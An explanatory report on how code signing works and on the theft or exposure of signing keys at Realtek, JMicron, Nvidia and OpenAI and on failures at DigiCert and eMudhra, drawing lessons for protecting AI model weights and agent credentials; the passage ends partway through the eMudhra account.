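# Lessons from code-signing key theft for securing model weights and agent provenance

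## Signatures, certificates and model weights: the basics

Code signing means attaching a digital signature to a piece of software so that anyone who receives it can check who released it and whether it has changed since. Computers and phones use these signatures to determine which programs and updates to accept. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency, divides the work among a developer, who writes the code; a signer, who manages the keys; and a verifier, usually part of the operating system or device, which checks the signature. The system depends on keeping the signing key secret, and thieves have repeatedly stolen such keys from software publishers.

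AI developers have begun to sign trained models, records of how they made the models, and the credentials of AI agents, in the same way that software publishers sign code. How far the lessons from software apply depends on what a signature does for a file and how stealing a signing key differs from stealing the file itself.

### Signing and checking a file

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

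The publisher holds two mathematically linked numbers, a secret signing key and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file m, the publisher computes its hash, H(m), and then a signature, s = Sign(signing key, H(m)), which ships with the file. The recipient's computer hashes the file it received, m′, and runs Verify(public key, H(m′), s). The check passes only if m′ has the same hash as the original and the holder of the matching signing key produced s. As far as is publicly known, computing the signing key from the public key is infeasible at the key sizes now required.

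A valid signature proves that the holder of *some* key signed the file. To learn whose key it is, the recipient needs a certificate. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard on the subject, describes a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject, meaning a person, organisation or system. The publisher sends its public key to a certificate authority (CA), which confirms the publisher's identity and then signs a certificate containing the name, the public key and the dates of validity. Because the certificate carries the CA's signature, it can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unprotected storage.

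The recipient's computer must also check the CA's signature, which requires the CA's public key. The computer holds only a limited number of such keys, installed in advance by its maker. These keys are its trust anchors, and they usually belong to root CAs. A root CA signs an intermediate CA's certificate, and the intermediate CA signs the publisher's certificate. The computer follows the signatures from the file up to a trust anchor, checking at each link that the certificate is within its validity dates and permits that use.

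The layers allow recovery from key theft, because a body higher in the chain can revoke the certificate of a publisher or intermediate CA whose key is stolen. Nothing sits above a trust anchor to revoke it, so the NIST white paper advises against making anchors permanent. A device with an unchangeable anchor has no remedy once someone steals the matching key.

Some systems do not use a public CA. A device maker commonly installs its own public key in the device's firmware, and an app store signs the apps it has approved with a key it controls. Without a CA, trust rests entirely on possession of the signing key, and Cooper and colleagues warn that the publisher cannot easily replace the key later.

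CAs and makers of browsers and operating systems have agreed on rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates, set out in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026). Under these rules, a certificate identifies the publisher and no particular piece of software. The CA checks the publisher's identity but does not inspect each program the publisher later signs.

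### Hardware for keys, and timestamps

A signing key kept as an ordinary file is easy to copy. A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores the key and does the signing internally. It receives a hash and returns a signature, while the key stays inside the device. Since June 2023, the Forum's rules have required CAs to ensure that publishers generate, store and use their code-signing keys in hardware of this kind.

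An HSM makes a signing key hard to copy, but an intruder who takes over the system around it may still be able to get a genuine signature on a malicious file. The NIST white paper lists this as a separate threat from theft of the key. The difference matters after a break-in because the intruder can sign only while the access lasts, whereas a thief with a copy of the key can sign anywhere until others stop trusting that key.

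Certificates expire, and the Forum caps the validity of those issued since 1 March 2026 at 460 days, much shorter than the working life of many programs. With a trusted timestamp, a verifier can go on accepting a signature after the certificate expires, provided the signature existed before then. The signer sends the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service with a synchronised clock, which adds the time and signs the combination. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) defines this service as one that helps to prove that a piece of data existed before a particular time.

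If a certificate runs from 1 March 2026 to early June 2027, a program that its publisher signed and timestamped in May 2026 can still pass the check in 2030, but the same program without a timestamp stops passing in June 2027. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), a study of code signing on Windows, points out that malware with a proper signature and timestamp also remains valid after its certificate expires. When a key is stolen, someone therefore has to revoke the certificate, because expiry alone does not stop timestamped malware from passing the check.

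### Withdrawing a certificate

Revoking a certificate means withdrawing it before it expires. Under the Forum's current rules, a CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that the signing key is compromised, or reasonable assurance that someone has used the certificate to sign malicious code. The CA may wait if an operating system or browser maker requests a delay because immediate revocation could cause widespread damage. One certificate can be used to sign many programs, most of them harmless, which is also why the CA sets an effective revocation date. Signatures timestamped before that date stay valid.

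News of a revocation then has to reach the computers that check signatures. The older method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a dated list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, which the CA signs and publishes. The client, which is the software that checks signatures, downloads the list and looks for the certificate's serial number. Any server can distribute the list safely because the CA's signature protects it. However, a client's copy can be out of date. The Forum requires a new list for code-signing certificates at least every seven days and lets each list remain current for up to ten, so a computer that downloaded its copy just before a revocation may accept the revoked certificate for another week or more.

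The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a query about a single certificate. The client sends the certificate's serial number to a server that the CA runs or has authorised, and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines "good" to mean, at a minimum, that no certificate with that number, currently within its dates, is revoked. A "good" answer does not establish that the CA ever issued such a certificate. The answer may also be a few days old, since servers can prepare answers in advance and the Forum allows four days between updates. For code signing, the Forum requires the list but not OCSP.

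Both methods fit websites better than software, because a website's certificate matters only until it expires. The certificate standard of Cooper and colleagues permits a CA to remove a revoked certificate from its list once the certificate has appeared on one regular list issued after its expiry date. *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues), a recent revision for very large systems, lets servers delete the records of expired certificates and advises clients not to ask about them. Discarding revocation records this way is a mistake for timestamped software, because the signature can remain valid after the certificate expires. Kim and colleagues conclude that CAs must keep revocation information for code-signing certificates available indefinitely.

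Sometimes the client gets no answer because the server is down, a firewall blocks the query, or the computer is offline. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* defines a hard-fail client as one that then rejects the certificate, and a soft-fail client as one that accepts it. Browser makers have struggled with this choice for years. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* presents availability as the argument against hard-fail. If every browser refused to proceed without an answer, a failure at one CA's server would cut users off from all the sites that depend on that CA.

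Most browsers therefore chose soft-fail, which doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the victim's connection. The attacker can block the query, and the browser carries on as if nothing were wrong. Mozilla likens the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Google Chrome disabled OCSP checks in 2012, partly for this reason, according to *The Slow Death of OCSP*, an issue of Feisty Duck's security newsletter.

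A thief with a website's key cannot use it without some control over the victim's network connection, as Mozilla notes, but a thief with a code-signing key needs no such control, because a forged program carries its signature with it and can arrive as a download or an email attachment. Under the industry requirements that Kim and colleagues describe, a client that cannot check the revocation status should therefore treat the file as unsigned. A client that soft-fails instead will treat malware signed with a revoked certificate as valid for as long as it cannot get the status information.

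### Weights and agents

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. To run the model, a computer puts an input through a long series of multiplications and additions that use these numbers. Anyone with the weights, a description of the model's design and enough computing hardware can run the model and change its behaviour by training it further.

A model's file size is the number of weights times the storage for each. Two bytes per weight is common, which gives 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, 140 gigabytes for one with 70 billion, and 2 terabytes for one with a trillion. Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks the trillion-weight model to about 500 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. Developers normally split a large model across many files and add small ones for settings and vocabulary, so a signature for the model has to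 cover the hashes of all these files.

Ordinary work produces many copies of a model's weights. Training runs save intermediate versions in case of a crash. A company that serves a model to the public loads the weights into many machines, often in several data centres, and a single copy of a large model may need the combined memory of several chips. Evaluation teams and cloud partners may hold further copies, and developers of open models let anyone download the weights.

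A signing key is much easier to protect than model weights. It is a few hundred to a few thousand bits long and never has to leave its hardware security module (HSM), because others need only the signatures. Weights have to be in the memory of the processors that compute with them, and an HSM is too small and too slow for that. Some newer processors try to give weights some of the protection that keys already have by encrypting their memory and issuing attestations, which are signed reports of the hardware and software in use.

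An AI agent is a program in which a model is given a goal and takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, using the result of each to choose the next. The agent acts through accounts, keys and tokens, so the systems it contacts need a way to identify it and whoever it is acting for.

### Two kinds of theft

A file has integrity if it is unchanged, authenticity if it comes from the named signer, and confidentiality if outsiders cannot read it. These three properties are easy to confuse.

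A developer's signature protects a model's integrity because altering even one weight changes the hash and makes the signature check fail. It also protects authenticity because the check fails if someone puts the developer's name on a different model, provided that only the developer controls the signing key. However, a signature does not prevent copying. A stolen copy is identical to the original, so its signature is still valid, and the thief can run the model without checking it.

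Signing a program does not hide it, though the field's vocabulary can obscure this. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues call the signature an "encrypted hash" in their slides, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, and the CA/Browser Forum defines a signature as an encrypted data file. However, Kim and colleagues note that Authenticode, the Windows signing format, contains no encrypted data. It stores certificates, a signature and a hash. Keeping a file secret requires encrypting the file itself with a different key, and whoever runs the program or model has to decrypt it at some point.

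A stolen signing key lets the thief sign arbitrary code in the publisher's name. The key is valuable because other people trust the publisher, not because it contains any product, and the thief still has to get a forged release onto somebody's machine. The publisher can have the certificate revoked and start again with a new key. The Forum's rules allow a CA to issue a new certificate to a publisher that has lost control of its key through theft or fraud, but after two such incidents the CA must refuse unless the maker of the operating system or browser expressly authorises another.

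Someone who steals model weights has the product itself, and can run, retrain, sell or publish the model without deceiving anyone about where it came from. Revocation doesn't help, because it depends on verifiers checking whether to trust a file, and a thief running a copied model has no reason to check. Issuing a new signing key doesn't make the copy any less useful either.

A thief who stole both the weights and the signing key could release a slightly changed copy of the real model that passed every signature check. This requires both thefts, because a thief with only the weights can't sign the altered model as the developer, and a thief with only the key can only sign some other model. The forged copy would keep passing until the developer noticed it, perhaps through an unexpected entry in a transparency log, a public append-only list of signatures.

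## Signing keys stolen or exposed at software publishers

In press reports, a "stolen certificate" nearly always means a stolen signing key, since the certificate itself is public. By 2010 attackers had gained use of keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware makers, and in 2022 an extortion group took two keys from Nvidia. In 2026 OpenAI twice treated its own keys as compromised. Each time, someone had to decide when and how far to revoke a certificate that also covered a good deal of legitimate software.

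### Stuxnet, 2010

Stuxnet was a computer worm that spread on USB sticks and damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It installed two drivers on each Windows machine it infected. A driver is a program that normally operates a piece of hardware and runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Stuxnet's drivers hid the worm on infected computers and USB devices, according to *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 2*, a July 2010 post on Securelist, the research blog of the antivirus company Kaspersky. Both drivers carried the signature of Realtek Semiconductor, a very large maker of computer components. Kaspersky's researchers checked the certificate with Verisign, the certificate authority that had issued it, and found that it was genuine.

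Later that month the security company ESET found another Stuxnet driver, signed in the name of a second hardware maker, JMicron Technology. Kaspersky could only guess how the attackers got the two keys. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* noted that both companies seemed to have offices in the Hsinchu Science and Industrial Park, which could point to an insider. Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* raised the possibility that Zeus, which was already known to steal certificates, or similar malware had infected both companies. If so, they had kept their keys as ordinary files on networked computers.

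It is also possible that neither key left its owner. Someone with access to a company's signing machine could have signed the drivers there, and the signatures would look the same as ones made with a copied key. Zhao and colleagues list Stuxnet as a notable case of key theft, but they put copied keys and misused signing machines in a single category.

The attackers signed the Realtek drivers on 25 January 2010, and the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda first identified the worm in the middle of June, nearly five months later. Security software often lets signed files through automatically, which Kaspersky thought might explain the delay. The attackers built the JMicron driver on 14 July, and within weeks ESET had found it and Verisign had revoked the certificate. The Realtek certificate had expired on 12 June, which may be why the attackers needed another company's key.

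Verisign revoked the Realtek certificate too, but Kaspersky warned readers that this would not protect them. The malicious driver would "still load without any warning", and revocation would only stop the attackers from signing more malware with the key. Even that was not guaranteed, because the part of Windows that loads drivers did not reliably check for revocation, as the security researcher Bill Demirkapi explained in a talk cited in *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022).

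Kaspersky also reassured owners of Realtek and JMicron hardware that their legitimate drivers would keep working. Yet earlier in the month its researchers had called it unfeasible to recall Realtek's certificate, because doing so would make an enormous amount of the company's software unusable. Both statements can be true, depending on the effective date of the revocation. If Verisign had set the date at 24 January 2010 and every computer had enforced it, Stuxnet's two drivers would have failed the check, and so would everything Realtek signed with that key from then until June. A date in July would have spared all of Realtek's drivers, but also both of Stuxnet's. No date could separate the two groups if Realtek kept using the key after the attackers had used it. A July date would have changed very little, because the certificate had already expired and signatures made after 12 June should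 not have counted as valid anyway.

The JMicron certificate posed the same problem on a smaller scale. Securelist's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4* reported that Kaspersky's monitoring network had detected the JMicron-signed driver only twice since 20 July, once in Russia and once in Ukraine. Kaspersky's database of trusted software held 124 programs signed with the same certificate, all of them clean, and JMicron had probably signed others that Kaspersky had never seen. Revoking the certificate entirely would have disabled all 124 to stop one rare driver. But the attackers had built that driver only days earlier, so backdating the revocation to 13 July would have blocked it without affecting anything JMicron had signed before then. A backdated revocation disables less legitimate software when the misuse of a key is noticed early.

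### Nvidia, 2022

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia's internal systems. The group claimed to have had administrator access for about a week and to have copied a terabyte of data, including hardware designs, firmware and driver source code. Nvidia confirmed only that the intruders had taken employee passwords and some proprietary information. Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to remove a feature that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and later demanded that the company make its drivers open source. To add pressure, it published some of the files, including two of Nvidia's code-signing keys. Nvidia must therefore have kept at least one copy of each key outside an HSM.

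Both certificates had expired long before the leak, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to screenshots published by Demirkapi and cited in Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Expiry should make a stolen key useless, because the thief cannot get a timestamp from before the certificate expired, but Microsoft had made an exception to keep old devices working. Its policy, quoted in Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), allows Windows to run a driver if the publisher's certificate was "issued prior to July 29th 2015" and chains to a supported CA.

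The certificate that expired in 2014 clearly qualifies for the exception. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* applies the exception to both certificates, while Vumetric treats the second differently because it expired after the cut-off. But Microsoft's rule depends on the date of issue. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) lists the second certificate as valid from 2015 to 2018, so whether it qualifies depends on the day in 2015 when Verisign issued it. The question mattered little at first, because all the malware that Tom's Hardware knew of was signed with the certificate that expired in 2014.

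Later versions of Windows 10 running with Secure Boot (a check on the software that loads at startup) require drivers to carry a class of certificate for which the CA investigates the applicant more thoroughly. Neither of the Nvidia certificates belonged to that class, so the danger was greatest on older systems.

The thieves announced this theft themselves on 24 February, so nobody had to detect it. By 5 March the researcher Florian Roth had found two hacking tools signed with one of the keys, including Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory. Other signed files soon turned up, including backdoors, remote-access tools and a Windows driver (Threatpost, 2022). The files appeared in VirusTotal, a database to which anyone can submit a suspicious file, so they prove that people were signing malware as Nvidia but not that they had attacked anyone with it.

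Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) recounts an August report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the group behind the Cuba ransomware had begun to use a driver signed with the Nvidia certificate. The driver was meant to shut down a victim's security software. A related driver with an Nvidia signature reached VirusTotal on 20 September, more than six months after the leak. Lapsus$ had published the keys, so any number of criminals could have had copies by then.

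Microsoft's early advice came from David Weston, who ran its operating-system security. On 3 March he recommended that administrators use Windows Defender Application Control, which restricts the programs and drivers that may run. They could use it to block Nvidia's drivers or allow only chosen versions. This avoids the problem of the Realtek certificate, because administrators can allow or block drivers individually, but somebody has to set it up on each network. Mike Parkin of the security company Vulcan Cyber objected that most Windows users could not manage this, and that Microsoft should simply stop accepting the expired certificates. Tom's Hardware warned that rejecting them might also block older, legitimate Nvidia drivers. This would presumably have affected owners of old graphics cards most.

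Sophos reported in December 2022 that the Nvidia certificate had been revoked, but did not say when. Revocation could only partly hinder these attackers, because they had other ways to get signatures. Of eleven closely related drivers that appeared between July and October, Sophos found that one carried Nvidia's signature, three carried the signatures of two Chinese companies, and seven had come through Microsoft's certification programme for hardware drivers.

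Nvidia could have prevented the abuse without affecting its customers by destroying each signing key when its certificate expired, since checking old signatures does not require the signing key. Instead, it kept a key whose certificate had expired in 2014 for almost eight years, with no further use for it, until the key was stolen.

### OpenAI's first exposure, March 2026

OpenAI signed its Mac applications in a workflow on GitHub Actions, a service that automates building and releasing software. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and the credentials for notarization. Before release, a developer submits the signed application to Apple for notarization, and Apple scans it for malware and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks downloaded software that lacks this approval.

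On 31 March 2026, an OpenAI workflow downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 10 April in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). Hackers had hijacked a developer's account and published two infected updates, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library. CPO Magazine reported that the attackers had tricked the library's lead maintainer with a fake web conference, and that the infected packages stayed online for three hours.

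OpenAI blamed a mistake in its own workflow configuration. The workflow referred to a component by a floating tag, which can later point to different code. It should have used a hash, which identifies one exact version. OpenAI had also set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have kept out the version involved, which was available for three hours.

It is uncertain whether the attackers got the key. The build system supplied the certificate to the job at a particular step, and OpenAI concluded from the timing and order of events that the malware had probably failed to send it out. The company had hired an outside forensics firm, but it has not published the detailed evidence. It still treated the certificate as compromised. It obtained a new certificate, released new versions of its four Mac products (ChatGPT, the coding tools Codex and Codex CLI, and the Atlas browser)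 and worked with Apple to block further notarization under the old certificate. It delayed full revocation until 8 May, 38 days after the exposure and four weeks after the announcement.

The main argument for waiting is notarization. A thief with the old key could still sign a fake ChatGPT but could no longer get Apple's approval for it, so macOS would block the program unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. The notarization credentials were exposed along with the key, so the thief might have obtained approval before new approvals were blocked. OpenAI therefore reviewed every notarization made with the exposed material and found no unexpected ones. It also promised to revoke sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

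Immediate revocation would have protected people an impostor might persuade to override the warning. Monitoring was a weak substitute because a thief can sign a file privately and send it to a few victims without creating any record at Apple. By comparison, the CA/Browser Forum usually requires public CAs to revoke within 24 hours.

Immediate revocation, however, would have caused macOS to block the apps before users could update them. A blocked application cannot run its own updater, so each user would have had to find and install a new copy by hand. At the same time, OpenAI was warning people not to trust installers from emails, advertisements or file-sharing links. If every Mac user had looked for an installer on the same day, impostors would have had an unusually good opportunity to distribute fake ones.

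Users still had problems after 8 May, despite four weeks' notice. heise online's *Alleged malware* reported that macOS was displaying malware warnings for older versions of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas and moving the applications to the trash. This happened to the Mac editors' own copy of Atlas. In some cases the warning appeared by itself after a restart. AppleInsider (2026) described similar complaints from around the world, although OpenAI had urged people to update through notices inside its applications. OpenAI had warned that old versions might stop working, but its explanation of the delay mentioned only new downloads and first-time launches, whereas some users lost applications they had been running for months.

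One of them, Matiello11 (2026), wrote in *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, a post on Apple's support forum, that macOS had also deleted a fresh installer downloaded from OpenAI's website. A single complaint does not establish why that happened. Two replies told the user to look for an "Open Anyway" button and to press it only if certain that the file came from OpenAI. An impostor would depend on that same override, and false malware warnings give honest users a reason to learn about it.

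On balance the delay was reasonable. The key had probably not left OpenAI's systems, anyone who had it would still have had to get past notarization, and the company had prepared to move faster if necessary. The case for waiting would have been much weaker if a theft had been confirmed, and weaker still on a system with no equivalent of notarization, such as the older Windows machines that accepted drivers signed with Nvidia's leaked key.

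### OpenAI's second exposure, May 2026

Five days after the revocation, OpenAI disclosed another incident. Attackers had tampered with TanStack, a set of open-source packages, and used it to spread malware that infected two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the intruders used these devices to access some of the company's internal source code repositories and took a limited amount of "credential material" from them. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI said that its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android "were impacted". It did not specify whether the stolen credentials included those keys. It found no malware signed in its name, and no evidence that the attackers had accessed customer data or its intellectual property, which would include model weights.

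The version numbers in OpenAI's two statements show that the replacement Mac certificate was also exposed. ChatGPT version 1.2026.051 was the first signed with the new certificate after the March incident, and the May statement lists 1.2026.118 as the last version signed with the certificate that OpenAI was about to withdraw. OpenAI had replaced the earlier key because a build job had exposed it. Within weeks, the new key was in, or reachable from, repositories that malware could enter through an employee's computer.

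OpenAI had been introducing better protections in stages since the first incident, including a minimum age for new packages and tighter security for the credentials in its build system. The two infected devices did not yet have the settings that would have stopped the malicious download. The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* reported that the French company Mistral AI had also confirmed an intrusion, and that hackers were offering its source code for sale.

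The response followed the same pattern as before. OpenAI isolated the affected systems, replaced all the credentials in the repositories, re-signed its applications and blocked new notarizations. It gave Mac users 30 days from the announcement, until 12 June, to update. AppleInsider pointed out that immediate revocation could have broken software people had already installed.

The case for waiting was weaker in May than in March. In March OpenAI had specific reasons to think the key had not left the build job, but in May the intruders had definitely taken credentials from the repositories where signing keys were stored. Yet the waiting period was about the same length, and OpenAI justified it in almost the same words. The notarization argument still held for Macs, where Apple would block a fake application whether or not the thieves had the key. It did not apply to Windows or Android, for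 which OpenAI promised newly signed applications but gave no date for revoking the old certificates.

Windows and iPhone users did not have to do anything because, according to applech2 (2026), a Japanese site about Apple products, OpenAI distributed those applications through Microsoft's and Apple's stores, which would deliver the updates. The disruption caused by revoking a certificate therefore depends largely on how software reaches its users. A publisher that can quickly replace every installed copy can revoke early with little disruption, while one that relies on users to download updates must choose between leaving a suspect key in force and disabling its own products.

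### Keys within reach of ordinary machines

At Nvidia and OpenAI, an intruder who got into an everyday working system could reach the signing keys without breaking into a specially protected device. Nvidia's keys were among the files on its internal network. OpenAI's keys were available first to a build job that downloaded code from the internet, and then through repositories that employees could open from their own computers. It is still a guess that Realtek and JMicron had the same weakness, though Kaspersky's theory of a certificate-stealing Trojan requires it.

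If Nvidia and OpenAI had kept their keys only in an HSM, Lapsus$ could not have published Nvidia's keys among copied files, and OpenAI's repositories would have contained no keys. In the March incident, malware inside the workflow might still have got the HSM to sign something, but only until the job ended. If the HSM kept a reliable log, OpenAI could have checked what the HSM had signed that day. If the company found nothing unexpected, it might not have needed to revoke the certificate, and Mac users would have kept their applications.

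A publisher can also limit the damage by giving each product its own key and certificate, so that revoking one certificate leaves the others valid. OpenAI's March exposure affected four Mac products, and the single JMicron certificate covered at least 124 programs. But separate certificates help only if the keys are also stored separately. In May 2026 OpenAI had different keys for four operating systems, and one intrusion forced it to replace them all.

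## Failures at certificate authorities and identity services

Malware can be signed in a publisher's name even if the publisher guards its signing key perfectly, because verifiers also rely on whoever vouches for the publisher. A certificate authority (CA) confirms the identity of thousands of publishers, and an identity service, the system that logs users in to a cloud provider's products, does the same for every account it serves. In April 2026 attackers obtained certificates in other companies' names from DigiCert, one of the largest CAs. Six months later a researcher found that eMudhra, a smaller CA, had published certificates whose secret keys anyone could compute. In 2023 spies used a key from Microsoft's identity service to read the email of senior US officials. The people and companies exposed had made no mistake, and most had no way of noticing.

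### The hardware rule and certificate lifetimes

The CA/Browser Forum has responded to key theft mainly by requiring publishers to keep their keys in secure hardware instead of ordinary files. For years this rule applied only to extended validation (EV) certificates, which a CA issues after investigating the applicant more thoroughly. Other publishers could keep their keys on a laptop or a build server. Since 1 June 2023 the rule has covered every publicly trusted code-signing certificate. The device must meet a recognised security standard, such as FIPS 140-2 level 2 or Common Criteria EAL 4+, and the CA must get evidence that the customer is using one. The CA can send the customer a USB device with a key already inside, accept a signed statement from the customer's device that the key was generated there, or rely on an audit report.

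The Forum has also cut the maximum lifetime of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days. This helps most when nobody notices a theft, because a thief can get valid timestamps on new malware only until the certificate expires. The longest possible run of undetected signing has therefore fallen from more than three years to about fifteen months.

Both rules limit what can happen to a publisher's key. They offer no protection if the CA gives a certificate to the wrong person.

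### DigiCert, April 2026

On 2 April 2026, someone contacted DigiCert's support staff through a customer chat channel and sent a ZIP file that looked like a screenshot. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* reports that it contained a Windows screensaver, which is a type of program. The program infected two computers. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that DigiCert found one infection the next day but did not find the other until 14 April.

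DigiCert at first attributed the delay to trouble with its security software, CrowdStrike Falcon. Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* reports a later clarification that one of the machines had no Falcon sensor and the other had one that was only partly configured. Falcon raised an alarm on the second machine, but the malware ran anyway, according to heise's *After malware attack*.

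From an infected computer, the attackers reached DigiCert's internal support portal. Support analysts could use the portal to enter a customer's account and see some of what the customer saw, including the initialization codes for pending code-signing orders. DigiCert gives customers these codes to collect their certificates once it has approved their orders. Each code was a bearer credential, meaning that DigiCert's system gave the certificate to anyone who presented it. The attackers therefore needed only a code and an approved order to obtain an EV certificate.

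The hardware rule did not stop the attackers because they never needed a customer's key. They could have a certificate issued for their own key, and keeping that key in an approved device would have met the Forum's requirement. DigiCert had already investigated the real customers, so the attackers also benefited from the extra checks behind an EV certificate. According to heise, the affected customers included the PC makers Shuttle and Lenovo. Neither could have prevented the fraud by protecting its signing keys better.

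By 17 April DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates. It explicitly linked 27 to the attackers, including 11 that outsiders had reported after finding them used to sign Zhong Stealer malware. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of discovery, as the Forum's rules require, but it relied on outsiders to discover some of them.

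Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* notes that DigiCert set the effective revocation date to the day it had issued each certificate. On any computer that enforces the revocation, this invalidates every signature made with those certificates, even if it was timestamped. Verisign could not have done this to Realtek's certificate in 2010 without disabling Realtek's own drivers. DigiCert's decision was easier because the attackers had presumably collected the 27 certificates before the customers did, so no genuine software had been signed with them. Some of the other 33 customers may have signed real programs, but if their certificates also dated from the two weeks of the intrusion, they had only recent releases to sign again.

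DigiCert has since hidden initialization codes from support staff who enter customer accounts, required multi-factor authentication for administrative work, restricted the file types customers can send, and improved its logging. Hiding the codes matters most, because an intruder who breaks into a support analyst's computer can no longer use them to collect certificates. The other measures make such a break-in harder.

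In a short notice in early May, DigiCert (2026) said the affair involved a limited number of certificates that it had "misissued" and quickly revoked, with no sign of wider impact on customers. The notice was mainly about a separate error in Microsoft's Defender antivirus software, which had removed genuine DigiCert certificates from users' computers. Microsoft issued an update to restore them.

### eMudhra's one-byte keys

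eMudhra is an Indian CA whose root certificates Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all trusted. On 30 April 2025 it held a key ceremony, a scripted and supervised procedure in which a CA creates the keys for new CA certificates. Eight of the intermediate CAs that came out of it, six for websites and two for code signing, had secret keys smaller than 256.

These were elliptic-curve keys. Everyone uses the same fixed point G on a curve. The secret key is a number d, and the public key is the point d × G, meaning G added to itself d times by the curve's rules of addition. Computing the public key from d is quick, but recovering d from the public key is infeasible when d is a random 384-bit number, because there are roughly 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. A one-byte key has at most 255 possible values. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, the security researcher Helme (2026)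 described recovering all eight secret keys, one of which was the number 4, from the public certificates in under a second on a laptop.

eMudhra posted its full account on 10 November 2026, and The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) summarises it. Staff generated 16 CA keys that day in HSMs from one manufacturer and meant to move them to HSMs from another at the company's sites in the US and Europe. Different makers' devices exchange keys only to a limited extent, so the team wrote a Python script to encrypt each key for transport and decrypt it again. They tried the script out during the ceremony, with the first HSM's certified security mode switched off under an approved exception.

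After this trial, the script read each secret key out of the HSM into the computer's memory and built a second copy from that. For the eight elliptic-curve keys, one faulty line of code kept only the first byte. Somebody then sent the defective copy for certification; its label was almost identical to the original's.

According to eMudhra, the HSMs had worked correctly. But an HSM can't protect a key from someone who can guess it or from staff who have permission to read it out.

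eMudhra missed several chances to catch the mistake. Nobody at the ceremony tested the strength of the new keys or compared the certified keys with the ones first generated. The certificates then passed automated format checks and two cycles of WebTrust, the audit scheme that browser makers accept from CAs. There was nothing irregular for a format check to find, since 4 × G is a perfectly valid point on the curve, and the weak keys produced valid signatures. As Helme points out, the only way to find out was to try small values of d. An audit that included this test would have needed less than a second to run it.

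The clearest warning came on 5 June 2025, five weeks after the ceremony, when Sectigo, another CA, told eMudhra that some of its certificate revocation lists had invalid signatures. In a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, eMudhra attributed the problem to an incorrect key configuration at six intermediate CAs (Mozilla, 2025). The signature on a revocation list has to match the public key in the CA's certificate, so a mismatch meant that eMudhra had two different keys where it should have had one. The lists had presumably been signed with the original, sound keys. eMudhra signed them again with the weak keys, which matched the certificates, and the report was marked as fixed. Mozilla's *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026), the tracker entry for the later incident, links to the 2025 report.

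In May 2025, Sectigo had cross-signed all eight intermediates, meaning it issued a second certificate for each one's public key under one of its own roots. Computers that trusted Sectigo but not eMudhra would therefore accept the weak keys too.

### Four blocks in four days

Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that a researcher known only as Wayne found the weak keys on 17 October 2026 while checking certificates in a database that browser makers share. Wayne demonstrated the weakness by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key.

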